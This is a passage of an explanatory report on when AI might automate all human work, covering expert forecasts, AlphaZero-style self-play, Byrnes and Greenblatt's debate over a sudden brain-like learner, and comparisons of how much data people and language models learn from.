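The survey question with the earlier dates was about "every task", though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as being about "most human professions". That description would explain why the dates for all occupations are so much later, but given the actual wording, a more plausible explanation is that the two questions make people think of different things. "All occupations" prompts people to think of the hardest job, and one job that AI can't do is enough to push the date back. "Every task" is more abstract,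 so people may picture ordinary tasks one at a time and forget that an employee also has to combine them, notice what needs doing and deal with whatever goes wrong.

The answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey, fit this explanation. Researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, and the same chance of them doing all occupations by 2037, ten years later. For a 50% chance, the dates were 69 years apart. The wording therefore had much less effect on how soon researchers thought full automation might happen than on how long they thought it might take. The 50% gap has also been closing, from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 56 in the newest.

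The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts about AGI from a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters, surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. This is a high standard for office work, but it excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

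A lower standard gives earlier dates. The blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The post also gives a 50% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Employers would still have to adopt the technology, get past regulations and adapt it to their own work.

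The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates back and forth. In its *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025), AI programs without human help by 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put this about three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. HotNews.ro gives the resulting dates as the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

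In mid-2026 the group shortened its forecast slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November 2026, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in capabilities as AI improves AI, so this forecast depends directly on the second step. The forecast moved out by several years and back again in nineteen months, which shows that it is very sensitive to new evidence and to assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

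The November update followed a METR report from inside Anthropic that also led several other forecasters to shorten their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on these revisions, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%. Its author thinks the AI Futures Project has gone too far, but he would be surprised if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slows development. He also suspects that many people are only now reacting to things the companies had been telling them for months. These dates are for automating AI research, which would come before automating all human tasks. The rest of the economy follows only if the automated researchers find something that works there too.

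A poll by the news site Cybernews suggests that quite a few researchers expect a breakthrough soon. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 66% thought such AI already existed or would exist within five years, while 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. These figures total more than 100%, so at least 18% gave both answers. The sample is small, but the two answers are compatible. Someone who gave both probably thinks that current methods fall short and expects researchers, human or automated, to fix them quickly.

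### Rare tasks and changing tasks

If the second step fails, companies are left with tasks that are too rare to repay the cost of training AI to do them, or that change before they can repay it. The vintage boat policy, for example, would produce far too few claims. If a new law changed car claims every year and each retraining cost the full $10 million, insurers would need 208,000 claims a year to break even.

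This objection may matter less for jobs than it seems. If ten clerks spend a fifth of their time on rare tasks and a model handles everything else, only enough work remains for two of them. The other eight could lose their jobs even though AI hasn't taken over every task. But the objection still counts against full automation, and it matters more in jobs where unfamiliar problems come up daily, as Patel thinks they do in software engineering.

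The best reply is that companies don't have to train a model for each rare task, because in-context learning makes adding a new task much cheaper. The insurer can give the model its boat policy, its guidelines and a few old claims with the correct decisions. If preparing these and testing the results costs $2,000, and each claim saves $48, the insurer breaks even after about 42 claims, or one month. The extra pages make each claim more expensive to process, but even if c rises from $2 to $5, the insurer breaks even after about 44 claims. When the policy changes, someone can edit the instructions instead of retraining a model.

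On this view, even a rare task is worth automating if it is made up of common skills, such as reading a policy, comparing dates and writing a polite letter, because the expensive training has already covered them. People work in much the same way, since a clerk can handle a new type of claim without going back to school.

The reply works only if the model does the job well enough after reading the instructions, and if someone can write down what it needs to know. A model can't follow the insurer's habit of phoning elderly customers if nobody mentions it. Some skills also take practice, and *My AI Opinions* says AI might take longer than expected partly because models may need a kind of lasting memory that written notes can't replace. A clerk who has handled fifty boat claims is usually better at the next one, but the model works from the same instructions it had for the first, unless someone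 has added lessons from the earlier claims.

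## The case that a different kind of learner is needed, and could arrive suddenly

A clerk gets better at boat claims by seeing how earlier decisions turned out, whereas a language model starts by learning to predict what other people wrote. Some researchers think learning to predict text will never be enough for a machine to take over all human tasks, and that the machine that does so will learn mainly from its own experience. A few of them expect such a machine to go from useless to better than everyone within about two years.

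Machines have already learned board games entirely from their own experience, going from random moves to beating the best earlier programs within days.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Early versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo were first trained to copy 100,000 games by top amateurs, and then played against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the next version, AlphaGo Zero, they explained that human knowledge is too expensive, unreliable or scarce for some problems. AlphaGo Zero was therefore given the rules of Go but no human games.

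Its neural network starts with random parameters. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it by repeating these steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game could continue. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that have worked well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages this into the scores of the moves that led there.
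2. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations went through each option. This usually produces a much stronger move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the results of the search, and its values get closer to the actual result.
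5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

For each position, training reduces a penalty of (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small term that grows with the size of the parameters. Here v is the network's estimate of the result, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and p and π are the move probabilities from the network and the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but half of the search's simulations go through it, training pushes the network's probability towards 50%. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player won, the first part of the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training pushes the value up.

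AlphaGo Zero doesn't need a teacher because its search finds better moves than its network does, and the rules determine who won. It played 4.9 million games in about three days. After three hours it was capturing stones like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had trained that version for several months. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to 0.

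Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for about 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master in 89 of 100 games. Master was trained partly on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human Go experts. This network played better at first and predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

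### One method, three separate players

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and tested the trained players in matches of 100 games.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier top program | Match result |
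|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days of training |

AlphaZero's training took hours because 5,000 specialized chips generated games at the same time. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, or one for every 240 that AlphaZero played.

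*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but each trained player could play only one game, partly because DeepMind built its network's inputs and outputs around that game's board and pieces. The chess network chooses from 4,672 encoded moves on an 8-by-8 board, so it cannot represent a move in Go. Its training also did not reward it for being able to learn another game.

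AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of the rules, which let it simulate any sequence of moves and score the final position. Most jobs don't have such complete rules. An insurer can't calculate how a customer will react to a rejected claim, and it can't test 44 million rejections on real customers. Self-play from scratch didn't work even for all games. As *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out, AlphaStar could not learn StarCraft II that way and first had to imitate a large collection of human games.

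### Why Byrnes expects a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks a much more general self-taught learner is possible. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects another kind of AI to do this with far less computing power.

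Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. People have used a single brain design to develop farming, science, computers and rockets, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Byrnes thinks the crucial part is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning system that starts out random. People operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot improve quickly with a few hours of practice, without anyone having to redesign their brains.

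With a machine like this, the cost of training AI for each task would matter much less. The insurer could give the vintage boat policy to a copy of the system that does everything else, and the copy would work out how to handle it.

Byrnes expects this learner to seem unpromising for most of its development. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation can't take them beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like learner wouldn't get the same head start, because people don't simply copy what they hear. When they don't understand a remark, they usually ask what it means. Children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy can even invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

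The new learner would therefore have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Few people would pay attention until it did something that language models couldn't. By then, Byrnes argues, it would have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of. Its developers could also make it larger, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

He guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. It might even happen within a single training run. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch. He expects this to happen in "probably 5–25 years", but is very unsure.

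The brain is good evidence that such a learner can exist, but little evidence of how hard one is to build. Researchers have studied the cortex for decades and still disagree about how it works. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs that could be enormously profitable rarely go unnoticed for years, but points out that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases. In the essay, he doesn't argue for two of his most important premises, that language models will fall short and that one graphics card would be enough.

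He has since changed how he describes the first premise. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he no longer predicts that language models will "plateau". Chess programs, after all, keep getting better at chess without becoming good at everything. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by what language models can now do, but he still expects them to struggle with problems unlike anything on the internet, in books or in the data that companies commission. This claim is more plausible than a general plateau but harder to test, because almost any success can resemble something in such a huge training set. The new proof of Erdős problem 728 is some evidence against a strict version of the claim.

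### Whether weaker versions would come first

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the new learner would come before the complete one. Developers might combine it with language models, which would speed up existing progress without replacing everything at once. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a much larger cluster of computers to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple idea has to be quick to develop. He wrote that thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but it still took many years of research to develop.

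Greenblatt's objection about imitation may be the most important. Even if brains don't learn by copying, developers could also train a brain-like system on human text. It would then become useful earlier, while still fairly weak, and people would have more warning.

Byrnes replied that this could make the system worse, just as a brain mechanism that made a person repeat whatever they heard would probably get in the way of understanding. He accepted that predicting what other people will say is useful, and objected only to automatically saying it. He added that a mixed system no better than a language model wouldn't contradict him, because his claim applies only once the new learner does something impressive that language models can't. Greenblatt countered that language models already transfer skills from ordinary computer code to quite different settings, and that people learn by imitation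 too.

The history of Go mostly supports Greenblatt's view that imitation and self-play can work together. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after training on human games. AlphaGo Master, which also used human data, beat the top professionals nine months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero showed that the human games were unnecessary and that a program could do better without them, but programs that used them reached superhuman play first.

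Greenblatt also pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes answered that language models are more like the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played quite well, and that the new learner would be like AlphaGo and its successors, though he said the comparison was imperfect. Greenblatt noted that the comparison implies a rather different future from the one Byrnes predicts, because language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new learner would then overtake people over a year or two using vast amounts of computing.

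They also disagreed about how large the gap is between good human play and strongly superhuman play. Byrnes had said that AlphaZero needed very little extra work to close it. Greenblatt measured the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely players' abilities vary. He placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median, which is better than about 98% of players, and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it.

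Based on AlphaGo Zero's training, Greenblatt estimated that ten times more computing adds 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill. At that rate, covering the remaining 5.5 standard deviations would take about 24 to 560 times more computing. His own estimate was 30 to 300 times, which he called very small in some ways but "not that small". For AI that matches top human experts in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase, so the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times more.

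How much this would slow things down depends on the hardware needed to reach human level. If one gaming card is enough, a company could find 300 more almost immediately, and even 40,000 is fewer than the 200,000 chips xAI used for Grok 4. If reaching human level takes one of the world's largest data centers, nobody could quickly multiply that by 300. Greenblatt expects early versions to need perhaps 1,000 times more computing than a human lifetime of learning, and thinks closing this gap would take a while. Byrnes replies in his essay that neuroscientists have written about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so once researchers understood the outline, they could quickly fill in the rest. This seems optimistic, since researchers would still have to work out which details matter.

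Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, and researchers should therefore get useful systems along the way. A reply compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place.

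### Other proposals for a new learner

Some people who want a different kind of learner don't expect it to arrive suddenly. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI leaves most of the learning to human engineers. People choose the data, decide which stage of training comes next and build a new version when the world changes. Real life keeps producing new and unusual cases, so a larger training set can't cover them all.

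They propose combining two ways of learning. The first is learning by observation, as a baby does when it learns the sounds of its native language. This works well with large amounts of data, but a system that learns this way struggles to tell causes from coincidences and can't decide what to look at next. The second is learning by action, as when a toddler learns to walk. This can produce completely new solutions but usually takes a great many attempts.

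Learning from observation and learning from action could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Observation would give the system a world model, so it could simulate actions before risking them in reality. Action would let it seek out informative situations, for example by pushing an object to see whether it falls. A third component would monitor signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and decide when to watch, act, plan or replay memories. An AI system working at an insurer might detect that it kept misjudging boat damage, request more cases and practice on them without waiting for an engineer.

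Researchers have already built parts of this. DeepMind's MuZero learned an internal simulation that could replace the real environment in Go and video games, so it didn't need the complete rules that AlphaZero was given. But Dupoux and colleagues say that researchers are still trying to extend such methods to more complex environments, and that no current system combines all the parts. They present their own design as a blueprint and report no working version.

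They also disagree with Byrnes about where learning starts, noting that no animal begins life with a random neural network. They suggest that developers imitate evolution to find good starting settings, from which each simulated creature would learn during its lifetime. If this takes many simulated lifetimes, one gaming card probably won't be enough. The existing parts of their design have appeared gradually, and some are already useful.

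David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo Zero, takes a view closer to the lesson of the Go programs. Dupoux and colleagues cite his 2025 article with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for the concern that language models can't get beyond existing human knowledge because they don't interact with an environment. The remedy would be to let machines act and learn from the consequences. The concern applies more to pretraining than to current models, which already practice on mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning.

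According to the same paper, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped make large language models possible, has also suggested that making models ever larger may be reaching diminishing returns. That is a reason to look for something new, but it doesn't show that any particular replacement will work.

A more modest proposal than one system that does everything is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which Machine Learning Times describes as a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task, but only one at a time. Developers would train it broadly on large amounts of data, as they do with language models, and then specialize it. This could eventually cover every human task if adapting the system took few enough resources, but someone would still have to arrange it for each one.

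### Why Byrnes and Bouchard expect opposite futures

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current AI lacks something basic and that making language models larger won't supply it. Bouchard concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely by the end of 2032. If the probability were spread evenly over Byrnes's range of 5–25 years, the chance by then would be roughly one in eight, more than a hundred times Bouchard's estimate.

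Bouchard and Byrnes disagree largely because Bouchard treats video, scarce data and changing work as separate problems, whereas Byrnes thinks one learning method would solve nearly all of them, as one does in the brain. Bouchard takes the lack of a useful alternative to language models as a sign that AGI is far away, but Byrnes would expect that lack to continue until shortly before the breakthrough.

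Current AI's failures at work can't settle the disagreement, since both sides expect those failures. Small experiments would be more informative. If a system that started from random parameters learned several unrelated tasks about as quickly as a person, that would support Byrnes even if the system earned no money. If such systems improved slowly over many years and became useful one job at a time, a sudden takeover of all human tasks would look much less likely.

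Byrnes doesn't think automated AI research is necessary for any of this. He expects language models to help researchers as search engines and programming tools do, but not to discover the new method by themselves. He also thinks developers may not deploy the new system before it becomes superintelligent, because they would gain more by improving it than by selling an early version. In that case, people could keep their jobs until very late, and employment figures would give almost no warning.

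## How much more data machines need than people

Byrnes and Bouchard both start from the observation that people learn from far less data than machines. Estimates of the difference range from a few hundred times to a million times, depending mostly on what is counted.

### Words heard and words read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that makes roughly 200 million words by the age of 18.

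AI companies rarely reveal how much text they used to train their best models, but developers of open models, which anyone can download, often do. A LessWrong post that criticizes both Byrnes and Bouchard gives figures of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout. If each token counts as a word, those are 75,000 and 200,000 times what the person took in. At three-quarters of a word per token, they are about 56,000 and 150,000 times as much.

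Patel puts the difference at "close to a million fold". He assumes that leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is close to a million only in the upper part of that range, since a million times the human figure of 200 million is 200 trillion. With 20 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 100,000.

The ratio also depends on the age of the person in the comparison. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children handle grammar like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Llama 4 Scout trained on 800,000 times as much. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters, gets a much lower ratio by comparing a 13-year-old with Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model.

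| Machine's training text | Person's words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion words (Chinchilla) | 100 million by age 13 | 14,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) | 200 million by age 18 | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion tokens (Llama 4 Scout) | 200 million by age 18 | 200,000 |
| 40 trillion tokens (Llama 4 Scout) | 50 million by age 5 | 800,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens (a high guess for a private model) | 200 million by age 18 | 1,000,000 |

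Nobody knows precisely how many words a child hears. Recordings of children up to age four suggest they hear a few million words from adults each year, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. Patel's rate gives about 130 million by the same age.

Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* claims that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate, a person would take in about a trillion words in 92,000 years, far fewer than recent models train on.

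A bigger problem with all these ratios is that the two learners don't end up with the same skills. Llama can write in several languages and answer questions about tax law, pharmacology and medieval history. No 18-year-old can do all that, and a model that only had to match one 18-year-old might need much less text. But the 18-year-old can do many things that Llama can't. The ratios are therefore only a rough guide to sample efficiency.

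### AlphaStar's years of practice

Player rankings in games make it easier to compare learners at a similar level. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in StarCraft II, a real-time war game. Only the top 200 players in each region of the world have that rank.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate the players in 971,000 games between people. At about ten minutes each, these games add up to 18.5 years of play. AlphaStar then improved by playing against other versions of itself.

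*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* says this second stage took 60,000 years of play, but gives no calculation. DeepMind's paper doesn't state a total either, so the LessWrong post works one out from the details of the training:

1. Twelve training setups ran in parallel for 44 days.
2. Each processed about 50,000 steps of play per second. DeepMind used all the data twice, so only about 25,000 of these were new.
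3. A step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time on average.
4. Multiplying 12 × 25,000 × 0.369 by the 3.8 million seconds in 44 days gives about 420 billion seconds, or 13,300 years.

Counting the reused data would double this to 26,700 years, still less than half of 60,000. The lower figure is more credible because anyone can check the steps, though it depends on reading the paper correctly.

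Bouchard deliberately exaggerates how much a human professional has played, assuming 16 hours of StarCraft a day from birth until turning professional at 35. That adds up to 23 years of continuous play. Practicing eight hours a day for ten years would add up to about 3.3 years.

| Professional's practice | If AlphaStar played 13,300 years | If AlphaStar played 60,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 570 times as much | 2,600 times as much |
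| 3.3 years | 4,000 times as much | 18,000 times as much |

Bouchard's claim that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster therefore relies on a doubtful figure for the machine and a figure for people that assumes they need far too much practice. The two errors shift the ratio in opposite directions, but using the lower figure for AlphaStar and a realistic amount of human practice gives an even larger gap than Bouchard claims.

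The comparison also depends on whether AlphaStar counts as one player. The 13,300 years cover all twelve setups, so each accounts for about 1,100 years, or roughly 330 times the practice of the player with 3.3 years. The other setups mostly supplied opponents, and a human professional also relies on opponents who have practiced for years. But a professional starts the game already knowing what soldiers and walls are for, and people learn games much more slowly in experiments that hide clues to what objects are for.

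### What children see, hear and touch

Children learn language while they look at things, pick them up and get reactions from other people, and a comparison based only on words leaves this out. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long argued that text alone is not enough, estimated in 2024 how much data a child receives through sight. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers in total. If each carries 10 bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1,150 terabytes. A training text of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes per token, takes up 20 terabytes. By this estimate, the child has received more than 57 times as much data as the model.

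The LessWrong post finds two errors in this estimate. Measurements of guinea pigs' eyes suggest that a fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, which makes the estimate eight times too high. Both eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first instead of doubling it. These corrections cut the estimate by a factor of about 13, to 86 terabytes. Training texts have meanwhile grown to 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes, so a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about as much data as a large open model is trained on.

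By the age of 12, the child has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes, around four times the size of the training text as stored on a disk. Text is easy to compress, though, because a token takes up 16 bits of storage but contains only about 4 bits of information. The post therefore uses a ratio of 15, and includes a guess that hearing, touch and the other senses would double it. By this measure, children get more data than language models, so the gap found by counting words disappears or even reverses.

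But the calculation removes the predictable part of the text while leaving in much of what is predictable about sight, such as the same kitchen seen every morning for years. The post acknowledges that it doesn't account for such long-term repetition.

Patel's estimate is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from all the senses by adulthood. A total of 100 billion would be about 280 tokens per waking second, while the post's figure for the eyes alone is equivalent to 3 million per second, about 10,000 times higher. With a total of 100 billion, large open models would still train on 150 to 400 times as much data as a person takes in. There is no agreed way to convert what people see into tokens, so it is hard to say whether children get much less data than machines or somewhat more.

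Byrnes argued in a comment on the post that this barely matters. He believes, from memory, that sight provides over 99% of the data that reaches the brain. But people born blind, and people who are deafblind, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at things that directly require the missing senses. If intelligence came from the volume of sensory data, losing almost all of it should do far more damage.

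This is a strong argument against explaining human learning by the capacity of the optic nerve. Whether it also shows that people learn from less data than models depends on the 99% figure, which Byrnes said he hadn't checked. If he is right, a 12-year-old who was born blind has received about 3 terabytes, well below the 20 terabytes in a large training text. If the post is right that the other senses add about as much as sight, the child has still received 300 terabytes, 15 times as much as the model.

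The argument also doesn't show that people could learn from words alone. A deafblind child can feel the shape of a cup, drop it, and notice that someone hands it back. Touch and sight give information about many of the same objects, so one can partly replace the other. A model trained only on text gets neither. The researchers quoted by Lancaster University think children learn language quickly because they use several senses at once, explore things that interest them and learn from other people. Most of this is possible without sight, and it could work with fairly little data if the child chooses what to explore next.

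Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. He doesn't say how many fewer, but if they took in 20 million, the ratio for open models would rise to between 750,000 and 2 million.

### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Another objection is that a baby doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps it should count as the human equivalent of pretraining.

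Patel replies that the results of such pretraining wouldn't fit in the genome. He puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. Even that is too high for the genome, because it uses a whole byte for each of the 3 billion letters of DNA. DNA has only four different letters, so 2 bits are enough for each, and the genome fits in 750 megabytes. The brain has 100 trillion or more connections, so the genome has at most one bit for every 17,000 of them. It can't list the strength of each connection the way a model's file lists each parameter.

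That rules out the idea that people inherit a trained network, but a short genome can still make learning much easier. Patel suggests that evolution produced good settings for learning and good loss functions, which are the measures of error or success that guide the brain's learning. The LessWrong post describes the same idea in terms of inherited drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and interest in other people. A drive can be simple to describe and still change what a child does all day. For example, a baby who finds faces interesting will spend thousands of hours watching people talk.

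Video games give some evidence that a rule that takes almost no space to store can decide whether a program learns a game at all. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to carry out a long series of actions before scoring any points, so a program that starts by trying random moves learns almost nothing. DeepMind's Agent57 had a simple extra rule, which rewarded it for reaching situations it had not seen before as well as for scoring points. It beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

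Inherited drives and biases can therefore explain some of the gap without DNA having to store text, but nobody has shown how much. According to the post, evolution took an enormous number of lifetimes to produce these drives, and developers might need a lot of computing to find equally good ones. Byrnes has written a great deal about drives, but on the post's reading, he thinks the main difference is in how the brain learns.

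Patel's second reply is that even if evolution accounts for all the text in pretraining, it doesn't explain why a trained model needs so much more material than a person to learn its next skill. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors. This comparison is fairer than the one between a baby and a random network, because the person has already benefited from evolution and schooling, and the model from pretraining.

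### What models learn from a child's share of words

The most direct way to compare people and machines is to give a model as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM challenge has done this since 2023, with one track that allows up to 10 million words of training text and another that allows up to 100 million. Participants can choose their own text or use the organizers' collection, which contains transcribed conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

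The early rounds let participants use the same text as often as they liked. The organizers found that more repetition gave better scores, and argued that people can also go back over their memories. Since 2025, competition entries have been limited to about ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that children don't experience everything they hear hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favors teams with more computers. Even ten passes over 100 million words means a billion words of practice, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. Byrnes argues that a person replaying an old conversation is mostly not taking in anything new, so replay uses up learning time instead of adding to it.

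The main test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of English sentences covering 12 areas of grammar. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other has a small error, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a point if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. Individual people score roughly 90%, and their combined judgments reach 96%.

According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model is GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round by learning both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Training it on 100 million words instead of 10 million raised its score by only five percentage points, from 81% to 86%.

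Later rounds have not clearly improved on this. For 2025, the organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit and used it as a baseline. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the baselines. The best baseline averaged 63.0 on the language tests, and the winning entry averaged 58.4. An entry in the smaller track did beat the baselines, by 58.3 to 57.3.

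In the 2026 round, the top English BLiMP score with about 100 million words was 80.75% on May 6, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In the 10-million-word track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports a score of 71.19% for its own model, against 71.66% for a version of GPT-BERT and 65.23% for the older GPT-2 design, using the leaderboard of July 21. Later entries may have done better. Researchers can now repeat the training data less, so the drop from 86% doesn't show that they have got worse at this.

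*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists other tests in the 2026 evaluation besides BLiMP, including keeping track of objects as someone moves them between boxes, inferring a made-up animal's traits from its category, and answering questions after some extra training. Other tests check whether a model has difficulty with the same words that slow down human readers, and whether it learns words in about the same order as children.

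The models do much worse on a test of everyday knowledge called EWoK, where guessing also gives about 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) claims the highest score in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing, 59.54%. Children learn a lot about the everyday world without anyone putting it into words, so a model that only reads should be at the greatest disadvantage on this test.

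On basic grammar, the gap is much smaller than the ratio of 75,000 suggests. Charpentier and colleagues found that some small models do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Most of that extra text must therefore improve other things, such as factual knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. Wilcox et al. (2025), reviewing the first round, likewise conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from about as much text as a person encounters, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

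Rarer grammar is harder for language models. To turn "The girl who is singing can dance" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes earlier. Children learn to do this although most questions they hear are much simpler. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky take this as evidence that people are born with constraints on what a grammar can look like. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models hardly do better than guessing on questions like these, whether they train on 10 million words or 50 million. They conclude that the results neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument. A different kind of network might learn the rule without having it built in.

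Models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at noticing when an answer in a conversation is irrelevant or gives too little information.

Making training more like childhood has not helped much so far. GPT-2 models that learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as those that learned from Wikipedia. Putting easy sentences first brought no consistent benefit. Models that could also learn from pictures did not beat the organizers' baselines, and those that got feedback from a larger model did not beat the best text-only entries. These results count somewhat against the idea that simple speech, sight or conversation explains why children learn so quickly. The evidence is weak, however, because few teams tried these methods and a captioned picture is a poor substitute for handling an object.

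The small models also have trouble with in-context learning. The organizers wanted to test their models by giving them instructions and examples, but found that the models had seen too little text for this to work reliably. They cite research showing that the internal mechanisms for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 12 to 25 times what a person hears and reads by the age of 18. Most children can learn the rules of a card game from a short explanation long before they turn 18.

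## Whether people learn better or start with more knowledge

People may need less data than machines because their brains learn better or because they start with more knowledge. For example, a child who learns a card game from a short explanation already knows what taking turns means and that players usually want to win, while a network with random initial parameters starts without this knowledge. The distinction matters for automation because developers can give a machine more knowledge by training it on more things, but they would have to invent a better way of learning.

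### Four possible rules or 1,024

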